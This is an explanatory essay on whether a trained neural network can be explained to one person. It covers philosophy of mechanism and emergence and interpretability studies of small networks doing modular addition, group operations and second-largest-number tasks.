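# Can One Person Be Told How a Neural Network Comes to Be Intelligent?

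## What it would take to explain intelligence to one person

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple, connected elements. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections. The design is loosely based on the nervous systems of animals, in which nerve cells pass signals to one another. These networks translate between languages, hold conversations, produce pictures and music, and do many other things that people once thought required a human mind. The engineers who build them know what every element does, but it is much less clear whether anyone can explain to another person, starting from the elements, why the whole network behaves intelligently. Part of the difficulty is saying what would count as such an explanation.

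### Units, weights and training

A neuron, or unit, in an artificial network takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes on a result. In one common design, the result is the sum if positive and zero otherwise. This arithmetic is all the unit does, and the number it passes on is called its activation. Suppose a unit has two inputs with weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 1. Given the inputs 3 and 2, it computes 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 2 + 1 = 0.5 and passes on 0.5. If the second input is 3 instead, the sum is −0.5, so the unit passes on 0.

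A network feeds the activations of some units into others. Take two units that receive the same two inputs, each of which is either 0 or 1. The first unit adds the inputs. The second adds them and subtracts 1, passing on 0 if the result is negative. A third unit takes the first activation and subtracts twice the second. If both inputs are 0, every unit passes on 0. If one input is 1, the first unit passes on 1, the second 0, and the third 1. If both are 1, the first two units pass on 2 and 1, and the third computes 2 − 2 = 0. The network therefore detects whether exactly one of its inputs is 1. A single unit of this type cannot do that, because if either input alone raises the sum from zero or below to 1, both together raise it to at least 2. The ability comes from how the three units are combined, which takes nine numbers to write down (six weights and three biases).

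Without the cut-off at zero, the third unit would compute 2 minus the two inputs, which is just another weighted sum. More generally, Havlík (2025) points out in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that if every layer of units were linear, any number of layers would merge into one.

A person can pick nine numbers by hand, but in larger networks training finds the numbers, which are called parameters or, loosely, weights. Suppose the two-input unit above outputs 0.5 for the inputs 3 and 2 when it should output 1.5. A small increase in its first weight raises the output by three times that amount, the same increase in its second weight raises it by twice that amount, and the same increase in its bias raises it by the same amount. Training changes each number in proportion to its effect on the output, for instance by adding 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. The unit now computes 0.65 × 3 − 0.9 × 2 + 1.05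 = 1.2, which is closer. Training a large network repeats this correction over a great many examples, for up to billions of parameters at once, without anyone deciding what a particular unit is for.

### Every part known

Researchers can inspect all of this arithmetic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the researcher who studies a network to a physicist who has perfect knowledge of particles and forces and can measure and move single atoms at will. But, they write, "we understand each individual part; however, we do not understand the system". Havlík quotes Anthropic, a company that builds language models (networks that produce text), admitting in 2023 that it did not know why the simple arithmetic each neuron performs leads to the network's behaviour.

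Someone could work through all of a network's sums for one photograph and see that they give the answer "dog". She still would not know what in the photograph mattered, or whether the network would label the same dog a wolf if it were standing in snow.

In *Bigger than a Blackbox*, the computer scientist Hill thinks we create the mystery ourselves. People look for a unit that stands for a wet nose or for fur, and when they don't find one, they call the network a black box. But they never had any reason to expect a non-human system to sort the world by human features. Hill considers the network a white box whose results don't fit familiar concepts. The warning about features is good, but the conclusion seems too quick, since someone can want an explanation of the dog in the snow without requiring it to be in terms of human features such as noses.

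The puzzle is older than computers. In *Monadology* (1714), Leibniz asked readers to imagine a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged until they could walk into it as into a mill. Inside, he wrote in section 17, they would find only parts acting on one another and nothing to explain a perception. He concluded that perception belongs to simple substances, which have no parts, and not to machines. Commentators disagree about how the argument works. Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, mentions some readings on which it depends on inexplicability and others on which it depends on the unity of the perceiving subject.

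Whatever its merits as an argument about felt experience, Leibniz's mill argument fails as an argument about intelligent behaviour, as the nine-number network shows. A visitor inside that network would find three units adding and subtracting. None of them could detect on its own that exactly one input is on. They can do it together because of how they are connected, so a visitor who inspects them one at a time will miss the explanation. The mill argument still raises a worry about size, because nobody can inspect a billion units and work out how they function together, as anyone could with three.

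### Mechanisms, true and false

The visitor should be looking for a mechanism. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, the philosophers Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. A mechanistic explanation of a phenomenon describes the mechanism that produces it.

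Machamer and colleagues give the example of the sodium channel, a protein in the membrane of a nerve cell. An electrical change spreads along the membrane and repels positive charges in a corkscrew-shaped part of the protein. The corkscrew rotates and a pore opens. Hairpin-shaped parts move into the pore, where their charges let sodium through selectively. Sodium ions flow into the cell and raise its voltage. Each stage produces the next. If someone writes A → B → C but cannot say what activity the second arrow stands for, the explanation has a gap, and Machamer and colleagues call it a sketch.

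Every mechanistic explanation also stops at some level of detail. Neurobiologists usually stop at molecules and ions, which their field takes as unproblematic, and leave out quantum mechanics. For an artificial network, the natural place to stop is the weighted sum, since describing the transistors underneath would help nobody. Above that level, there is more choice about how to divide the network into parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) discuss this in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, a paper about the field that tries to work out the mechanisms inside trained networks. They point out that mechanisms nest inside one another, and they doubt that a network has one true division into parts. The best division depends on the purpose, such as controlling the network's outputs or detecting deception.

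An explanation of this kind can be intelligible and still be false. In 1954 the physicist George Gamow proposed that amino acids line up to form a protein by fitting into holes in the DNA molecule. The biologist James Watson revised the proposal, placing the holes in RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. The proposal had entities, activities and the right end product. Biologists abandoned it when they found that the RNA in ribosomes, where cells assemble proteins, has very similar sequences across species. The holes could therefore hardly differ enough to account for the different proteins.

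Anyone who explains a network can make the same mistake. Like the nine-number network, a second network outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Its first unit subtracts the second input from the first, its second unit subtracts the first from the second, and its third unit adds the two activations. But when both inputs are 1, its first two units have activations of 0 and 0, while those of the original have 2 and 1. Somebody who had seen only the outputs might explain either network by describing the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore require a faithful explanation to match the activations in between as well as the outputs.

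### Rules that anyone can follow

Suppose now that somebody has the mechanism complete, without gaps and down to the floor. She may still be unable to say what the system will do. The usual illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of cells, each of them alive or dead, and each with eight neighbours. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive at the next step. A living cell with two or three living neighbours survives. Every other cell is dead at the next step. Here are four steps in the career of a five-cell pattern known as the glider:

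```
start    step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

Anyone can check this with a pencil. At the start, the topmost living cell has one living neighbour and dies, while the dead cell at the left end of the second row has three and comes alive. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell to the right. On an otherwise empty grid it therefore repeats this movement forever, so working out four steps is enough to tell where the glider will be at step four million.

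The R pentomino is also a pattern of five cells, but nobody knows a shortcut for predicting what it will do. It scatters debris and ejects gliders before settling down after 1,103 steps, which people learned by running it. The philosopher Bedau (1997) uses this case to define his term in *Weak Emergence*. A large-scale property of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule that governs the parts, the starting conditions and the outside conditions, "but only by simulation", that is, by stepping through the rule. In the broader sense, emergence covers any behaviour of a whole that no part shows alone and that is hard to foresee from the parts. Bedau calls his version weak because it involves no new forces. Everything in Life follows from the rule and the starting pattern. A strongly emergent property would act back on the parts with a power of its own, which he finds "uncomfortably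 like magic" and of no apparent use to science.

The lack of a general shortcut can be proved. Conway showed that gliders and the patterns that emit them can serve as the logic gates of a general-purpose computer. Since no procedure can decide for every computer program whether it will ever stop, none can decide for every Life pattern whether it will ever stabilise. Bedau adds that a being with unlimited calculating power would still have to simulate the pattern as we do, only faster. Some critics reply that weak emergence is a fact about what we can know and not about the world. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* responds to this objection, but someone waiting for an explanation faces much the same difficulty either way.

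Coarser predictions are still possible. Most random starting patterns soon produce a glider, and one can measure how often by running enough of them. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, found that simple models of the whole grid easily predict its large-scale behaviour once fitted to simulation data, while a model built up from the cells fails badly.

### What follows for networks

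The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if nobody can compute its future faster than by running it. Some writers on AI safety argue that a capable network at work in the world is probably irreducible, as ecosystems seem to be. They conclude that nobody can find out what it will do faster by studying its insides than by running it.

The argument proves less than it seems to. The result about Life concerns unlimited runs on an unlimited grid, whereas a typical network computes a single output in a fixed number of layers and then stops. Running the network takes little computation, and predicting one output was never the difficulty. The argument is stronger for a system that uses its own outputs as inputs and acts on surroundings that change in response. Even then, a proof that no method works for every pattern doesn't show how many patterns have their own shortcuts,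 as the glider does.

Trained networks are also far from arbitrary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can do well on examples it has never met only by exploiting regularities, and that regularities make a thing compressible, meaning that it can be described much more briefly without losing what makes it work. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. This is a decent reason to expect that a capable network has some description shorter than the list of its weights, but a weaker reason to expect one that a person can read. They note that a zip file is compressed too, yet it is not an explanation. They treat the claim that humans can understand the algorithms inside such networks as a conjecture on which the whole field depends. Others hold that a learned skill, such as a chess program's, cannot be shortened enough for a person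 to understand.

Havlík is more pessimistic. He considers the abilities of language models emergent, meaning that they cannot be derived from the activity of single neurons. Part of his evidence is an experiment by Summers and Dinneen (2021), who changed a single weight by about one part in ten billion before training began. The effect could be as great as that of starting again with entirely new random weights. This is a reason to doubt that anyone can predict which network training will produce. But just as one can explain a river's course without having been able to predict it, how hard the finished network is to explain is a separate question.

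### The two watchmakers

Whether a person can understand a large system depends as much on how its parts are organized as on how many there are. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and computer scientist Simon (1962) approached this through a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both build equally fine watches of about 1,000 parts each, and both are often interrupted by the telephone. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and makes a watch from ten of the larger ones, so when he is interrupted he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

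If there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Tempus finishes a watch without interruption about 44 times in a million attempts. Hora finishes a subassembly without interruption nine times out of ten. He has to make 111 subassemblies per watch, but he loses only about 5 parts' worth of work at each interruption, while Tempus loses about 100. Simon roughly calculates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long to make a watch. He concludes that complex things that arise step by step, for example in evolution, will mostly consist of stable parts within parts.

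Simon imagines a well-insulated building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, almost regardless of its neighbours, while the building as a whole takes days. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to track the temperature throughout the building. Such a system is nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. One can therefore study each part almost alone, then treat it as a single unit when studying the whole. Simon suspected that we might be largely unable to understand complex systems that lack this structure, because analysing them would require keeping track of every interaction at once.

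A neural network has no obvious division into parts. In the plainest design, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Training also differs from Hora's way of building watches, since it adjusts all the parameters together and never needs a half-finished piece to be stable on its own. If a trained network does have distinct parts, the boundaries between them lie in the pattern of strong and weak connections that training produces, and someone has to find them. Physical position is a poor guide to such boundaries in brains as well. Simon remarks that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over great distances.

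### An explanation exists, but for whom?

Anyone who runs a network and saves the intermediate numbers has a complete record of its arithmetic. In a sense this record explains the output, but it may be too long to read in a lifetime. Bedau says that derivations by simulation in general can be too detailed and unstructured for anyone to survey.

The usual reference for epistemic opacity, which allows for this distinction, is the philosopher Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook follow him in treating opacity as a lack of knowledge about the elements of a system that matter for what someone wants to find out. Opacity in this sense is relative to a person and a time, so a network can be more opaque to its users than to its developers, and it can become clear within a year.

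The common complaint that nobody understands neural networks can therefore mean that no one has found the explanation, or that an explanation exists but is too long for one person to grasp. More research may solve the first problem. The second requires a shorter explanation, or many people who each understand part of it. People often reply that no single person understands an airliner either, which is relevant only to this second problem.

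### Five tests

"Understanding" is too vague a word for comparing a three-unit network with a language model or a worm, so this report divides it into the five tests below. Each one measures what a person can do after receiving the explanation. The division is new, though several of the tests are older.

1. Follow every step. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton called a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. At one multiplication a second, a network that uses each of a billion weights once would keep that person busy for more than thirty years.
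2. Predict the effect of a change. Williams and colleagues, citing the philosopher James Woodward, count it a key virtue of mechanistic explanations that they show how one might alter or control a phenomenon. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, an image-recognition network that could take an apple for a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Once researchers had found units in CLIP that respond to pictures and to written words alike, such mistakes were easy to foresee.
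3. Rebuild the system by hand. Simon observes that a sufficiently clear and complete description of an object allows one to reproduce it. Copying a file of weights does not count, and neither does running the training again. Training is a recipe, and a cook can follow a recipe without knowing why the dough rises. The test is whether the person could write down parts that do the job, as one can with the nine numbers.
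4. Account for measured performance. If a network answers 97 questions out of 100 correctly, the explanation should yield about that figure and say something about the three failures. An account that covers only part of the score has left some of the mechanism out.
5. Look up any part on demand. Here the person need not hold the whole system in mind. She chooses a part, finds a description of what it does and why, and can follow it. This is easiest where a system is nearly decomposable, because the description of one part then need not mention all the others.

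The nine-number network passes all five. Larger things, even fairly small ones, pass some and fail others. In an ordinary front door's pin-tumbler lock, the key's notches lift a row of spring-loaded pins, each cut in two. When every cut lines up with the edge of the cylinder, the cylinder can turn. A reader of this description can follow the steps and predict that filing one notch deeper will spoil the key, but few readers could make a lock. A machinist could make one from good drawings without ever asking why the pins come in two pieces, just as a mechanic can assemble a bicycle without being able to say why it stays upright when it rolls without a rider.

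Neither the reader nor the machinist would know from this how long a burglar would need to open the lock, and a person can also know that without knowing the rest. Simon describes a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. Opening it by blind trial takes fifty billion billion attempts on average, but only about five hundred if a defect makes each dial click at its correct setting. A thief who knows about the click can explain almost exactly how many attempts the safe takes to open, and may have no idea how the dials move the bolt.

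## A small network explained in full

A person chose the weights of the nine-number network, so how it works was never much of a mystery. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to explain a trained network completely. The network does addition modulo 113, which means it takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112, adds them, and gives the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 and 50 give 37.

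### From memorising to adding

The network is a transformer, the design that language models also use, but it has only one layer. Its layer sizes imply about 227,000 parameters. The input consists of the two numbers and an equals sign. The network turns each of these three symbols into a list of 128 values, called its embedding. The embeddings start out random and training adjusts them, so at first nothing in them indicates that 57 follows 56, or that it is a number at all. An attention step then carries information from the two numbers to the position of the equals sign, where 512 units with a cut-off at zero process it. Finally, the network produces a score for each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the answer with the highest score.

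There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800, for 40,000 passes through the set. The network soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on the rest, so it had only memorised the answers. After around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on questions outside the training set rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump grokking.

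The jump in accuracy on new questions followed a gradual change inside the network. Nanda and colleagues found this by identifying the parts of the finished network that did the adding and tracing them back through training. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400, the adding mechanism grew alongside the memorised answers, while accuracy on new questions hardly moved. The jump came between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the memorised answers faded. The likely cause is weight decay, a part of the training procedure that keeps shrinking all the weights, since the adding mechanism needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never made the jump. Nanda and colleagues could explain the jump afterwards, but they had no general way of predicting when one would come.

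### Adding by turning

The procedure they recovered works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The hour hand starts at 300 degrees and turns another 150, and 450 degrees is the same position as 90.

The network stores an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine. If the hour hand has length 1, the cosine is the height of its tip above the centre of the clock, and the sine is the tip's distance to the right. Ten o'clock is therefore (0.5, −0.87) and five o'clock is (−0.87, 0.5). Two identities from school trigonometry give the position of the sum:

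```
cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B
```

For ten and five, the first line gives 0.5 × (−0.87) − (−0.87) × 0.5 = 0. The second gives (−0.87) × (−0.87) + 0.5 × 0.5, which is 1 apart from rounding. The tip is level with the centre and 1 to the right of it, at three o'clock.

The network still has to turn this position into an answer. It gives each candidate a score, the cosine of the angle between the candidate and the sum. A third identity supplies it: cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C. Here the first term is zero and the second is just the sine of the candidate's angle, so the scores are:

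```
answer   12     1     2     3     4     5     6     7     8     9    10    11
score     0   0.5  0.87     1  0.87   0.5     0  -0.5 -0.87    -1 -0.87  -0.5
```

Three gets the highest score. In general, the score for a candidate c is cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle of one step around the circle. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and on this clock that happens only when c is the right answer.

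With 113 numbers on the circle, one step is only about 3.2 degrees, so the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. Small errors in the weights could easily reverse that order. The network avoids this by using five circles with steps of different sizes. On one of them, adding 1 moves the hand 14 places instead of one, a turn of about 45 degrees. On the others it moves 35, 41, 42 or 52 places. Nanda and colleagues call these five numbers the key frequencies. The network adds up the scores from all the circles. If the circles counted equally, the right answer would get 5 and the answer next to it about −2, because it scores 0.71 on the first circle and less than zero on the other four.

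### Checking the explanation

A tidy account can be wrong, as Gamow's account of protein assembly was, so Nanda and colleagues looked for several kinds of evidence. They first broke the embeddings down into waves. With 113 numbers, 56 frequencies are possible, but only six had any appreciable size, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of those. The weights that lead from the 512 units to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder of under 0.55%. They also approximated all 1.4 million scores (113 for each question) by a weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), one for each frequency. This sum accounted for 95% of the variation.

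They also tried ablation, which means switching off part of a system to see what changes. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's loss, a measure of its error. Removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing all the others together cut the loss by 70%. So the parts of the scores that the formula doesn't capture don't seem to help the network add.

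Nanda and colleagues described the individual units less completely. For 433 of the 512 units, a simple formula with waves of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the activation. When they replaced those 433 activations with the formulas, the network's accuracy stayed the same and its loss rose by 3%.

### Clock and pizza

The explanation covers one network and a few close relatives. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found a second procedure besides the first, which they called the clock. The second appeared in networks whose attention step they had fixed so that it could only average the two numbers' positions.

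Averaging the positions of two numbers on a clock face is enough to add them. On a clock, 10 and 5 add up to 3, and the point halfway between them lies a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim, in the direction of 7.5. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their halfway point lies near the rim, in the direction of 1.5. Both points are on the same straight line through the centre, as are the halfway points of all the other pairs that add up to 3. Each answer has its own line, and the regions closest to each line look like slices of a pizza.

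This procedure works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The halfway point of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is that of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. On a circle of 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still produce weak scores. Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by removing circles from the networks. A pizza network answered 32.8% of the questions correctly with one circle left and 91.4% with three, while a clock network with three circles answered them all correctly. The pizza formula is the clock formula multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides. For single circles in the pizza network, they found that it explained over 99% of the variation in the scores, against about 75% for the clock formula.

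The two intact networks give the same answers, so nobody could tell from their answers which procedure each one uses. Many other networks used neither procedure. Of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles by Zhong and colleagues' fairly strict criterion. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more tangled curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. A full explanation of one network that adds therefore does not explain how networks add in general.

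In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that even for the networks that did use circles, earlier researchers had described what went into the layer of 512 units and what came out, but not how the layer got from one to the other. The clock requires multiplication and the pizza requires doubling angles, but the units can only add weighted inputs and replace negative totals with zero. The researchers found that in pizza networks, the layer does something like estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, as students do in calculus. Each unit acts as one rectangle, and the exact area under the curve is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). In the network they studied most closely, the total area of the rectangles came within 3% to 5% of the exact value.

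Yip and colleagues also found why pizza networks can look like clock networks when judged by their outputs alone. Most units carry a second, fainter wave at twice their main frequency, which strengthens the scores exactly where the pizza method leaves them weak. As a result, the clock formula fits the network's complete scores better than the pizza formula does.

### Shuffles and rival explanations

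Clock arithmetic is an example of what mathematicians call a group. A group is a set of things and a way of combining any two of them to get something in the set. One of the things must change nothing when combined with another (such as adding 0), and each must have a counterpart that undoes it. When three things are combined in a row, the result must be the same whether the first two or the last two are combined first. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards also form a group, in which combining two shuffles means doing one after the other, which has the same effect as a single shuffle. Unlike in addition, changing the order of the two shuffles can change the result.

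Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), extended the clock account to groups like this one. On their account, the network turns each shuffle into a matrix, a table of numbers that works like a rotation, then multiplies the two matrices and selects the answer that matches the product. Stander and colleagues, who studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), held instead that each unit deals with a set of shuffles, called a coset, such as all those that move the second card to fourth place. The unit stays near zero if the correct answer belongs to the set and otherwise raises the scores of the shuffles outside it, so that together the units rule out every answer but the correct one.

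Both groups had evidence. Stander and colleagues had intervened in their networks in various ways, and the results agreed with their coset account. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these interventions on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results still agreed with it. Such experiments can refute an explanation, but an explanation that survives them may still be wrong. The ablations of the clock network should be read with the same caution, although the formula's close fit to that network's scores is separate evidence.

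### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Wu and colleagues used a stricter test, which Gross and colleagues had developed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Anyone can prove that a network answers 95% of questions correctly by running it on every question, which takes many steps but no understanding. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to prove the same thing in fewer steps, just as someone who knows that the glider repeats after four steps doesn't have to run it for four million.

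In practice, the researchers write a program that receives the network's weights and the proposed explanation. It returns a percentage of questions that the network is certain to answer correctly. This guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can only make the percentage lower. Wu and colleagues' program goes through these steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
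2. It works out how far the right answer's score is ahead of the runner-up's in the idealised network.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones in a way that eats into that lead.
4. It counts the questions on which the lead is larger than this limit.

If the right answer leads by 10 points and the difference can be at most 4, the real network must be right. If the difference could be 12, the program has proved nothing about that question, even though the network may well get it right. An explanation does well if the program is fast and the guaranteed percentage is close to the true one.

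Wu and colleagues' own explanation combines parts of the two earlier ones. Each shuffle of five cards corresponds to a way of moving five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions onto one another. The units compare these points in pairs, with at least one unit for each of the 25 ordered pairs. A candidate's score therefore depends only on how it differs from the right answer, in the same way for every question, so the program can check the idealised network on one question instead of 14,400.

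Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the shuffles. Running every question took an average of 2.2 seconds per network and showed that all of them were perfectly accurate. The program based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%, but the guarantee was near 100% for roughly half the networks and zero for most of the rest. When they inspected the failures, they found that 45 of the 100 networks did not work as they had thought. Some, for example, lacked units for certain pairs of points. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%. The program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network.

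This last result is less damning than it sounds. Turning an informal explanation into a program involves choices, and Wu and colleagues concede that theirs may have been too pessimistic about cosets. They accept that the earlier accounts describe single units correctly, but object that neither makes clear how the units combine. A proof also has to assume the worst case for every small irregularity, and Gross and colleagues found that the resulting errors add up and are a main obstacle to short proofs. For the pizza network whose rectangles were 3% to 5% off, Yip and colleagues could prove only that the error was below 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. Surprise accounting, another way to evaluate an explanation, does not require a proof. Despite the limits of proofs, I know of no ablation that would have shown so clearly that an explanation held for 55 networks and not for the other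 45.

 All 100 had fitted what both earlier accounts reported about single units.

### One description for all of them?

The variety of procedures that Zhong and colleagues found suggested that an explanation of one network might not carry over to the next. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock, the pizza and the cosets are all versions of one procedure. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. If a number below 15 leaves 2 when divided by 3, and 3 when divided by 5, it can only be 8. A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors the way 15 can. But a unit tuned to one frequency is active only for answers on one part of its circle, which narrows the possibilities in a looser sense. Units with other frequencies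 narrow them further. In networks of one to four layers and under many training settings, McCracken and colleagues could replace the units with fitted waves without losing accuracy.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock does not occur in practice. They downloaded one clock network and one pizza network from Zhong and colleagues and examined the inputs to the units, before the cut-off at zero. In both networks, the pizza's halfway points accounted for more than 99% of the variation in those inputs. If this holds generally, the middle of the original explanation needs correcting, because the network averages the two positions before the units do the rest of the computation. The formula for the final scores can stay, because Yip and colleagues had already shown how a pizza network produces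 clock-like scores.

Part of this disagreement is about how coarse a description should be. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) points out that many different circuits can carry out the same algorithm. The account based on remainders covers more networks than the pizza account does, but it isn't enough to predict that a particular network will be weak on nearly opposite numbers.

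We have better reason to expect the ingredients to recur. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Group Representations* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any finite group, training leads networks to the group's basic matrix descriptions. For clock arithmetic, these are the circles with their different frequencies. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of waves in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another.

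### What one reader can do with the explanation

Someone who has learned the clock procedure can follow every step with a pencil. To do the network's own arithmetic by hand, at one multiplication a second, they would need about 63 hours to use each parameter once.

She can also predict the effect of many changes, for instance that deleting frequency 14 will harm the network's performance and deleting frequency 20 will not. The explanation even helps where ordinary ideas about arithmetic mislead. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) left some elements out of training, then tested networks on combining them with the element that changes nothing. No network could do it reliably, though a child who knows that adding 0 changes nothing can apply this to a number she has never seen. We would expect the networks to fail if 0 is just another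 position on the circle and training never gave the missing numbers a position.

A person can also rebuild the network. Zhong and colleagues give a version of the pizza algorithm that needs only four absolute values per circle, and two units with a cut-off at zero can produce each one. For a clock with 13 hours, one circle and eight units are enough to get every sum right, and anyone can take the weights from a table of cosines. The same method works for a clock with 113 hours, but it needs more circles.

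The explanation accounts for the measured performance, since the formula answers all 12,769 questions correctly and the trained network answers nearly all of them correctly. A short proof would establish less. A reader can look up what each of the 433 units with a frequency and a formula does, but the other 79 units have no description as good.

This explanation was possible under unusually favourable conditions. The network does only one task, whereas a language model that adds two numbers also does many others. Researchers could check every possible question. They also knew the mathematics of waves and circles beforehand, so they could recognise it in the weights, whereas nobody has a formula to look for in a network that tells dogs from wolves. Even so, Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work, and other researchers were still revising their account more than two years later. McCracken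 and colleagues don't know why the simplest networks use nearly all the available frequencies while slightly more elaborate ones use only a handful, or how many units each frequency requires.

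## A network of 432 numbers that resists explanation

When researchers don't already know the mathematics that a network uses, even a few hundred parameters can be too many for them to explain. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, released a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, which introduces the collection, the largest network the group more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC failed to explain the next one it seriously attempted, which has 432.

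### Finding the second-largest number

The networks that ARC has studied longest take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. Given 2, 7, 5, the answer is the third position. People can do this at a glance, and a programmer needs only a few lines of code.

These networks are recurrent. They read one number at a time, use the same weights at every step, and carry information forward only in the activations of their units, which together make up the hidden state. The state starts at zero and changes by this rule, with the usual cut-off at zero:

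```
new state = cut-off(W × old state + v × next number)
scores    = U × final state
```

The list v has one weight for each unit, the table W has one for each ordered pair of units, and the table U has one for each pairing of a unit with a position. The network has no biases, so with 16 units and ten numbers to read, it has 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 parameters.

The simplest case has two units and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. ARC gives weights for it that anyone can write down by hand. At each step, unit 1 adds the next number, subtracts its own old activation and adds that of unit 2. Unit 2 subtracts the next number, subtracts its own old activation and adds that of unit 1. The score for the first position is unit 1 minus unit 2, and the score for the second position is unit 2 minus unit 1. Here is what happens with 3 followed by 1:

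```
                  unit 1              unit 2
start             0                   0
after reading 3   3                   -3, cut to 0
after reading 1   -3 + 0 + 1 = -2,    3 - 0 - 1 = 2
                  cut to 0

score for position 1:  0 - 2 = -2
score for position 2:  2 - 0 =  2
```

The second position wins, which is correct, since 1 is smaller than 3. This happens because, after both steps, unit 1 holds the second number minus the first and unit 2 holds the first minus the second, with negative results replaced by zero. The network is right on every pair of unequal numbers.

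### Deducing a score from the weights

Training rarely produces weights as neat as these, so researchers need a criterion for when a messier network counts as explained. ARC defines an explanation of why a network performs well as an estimate of how well it performs, deduced from its weights, and calls this a mechanistic estimate.

People usually estimate a network's accuracy by sampling, which means running it on random inputs and counting the right answers. With 10,000 random sequences, the typical error for the 432-number network would be about 0.2 percentage points. But sampling doesn't explain the result. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical network that outputs 1 on all hundred inputs anyone has tried, although a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0. Sampling would give an average of 1. A mechanistic estimate may count those hundred inputs,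 but it must assume an average of 0 for all the others until somebody finds something in the weights that explains the 1s.

The distinction is still somewhat loose. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher admits that the group has no clear definition of "mechanistic". The working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles behaviour that has been examined.

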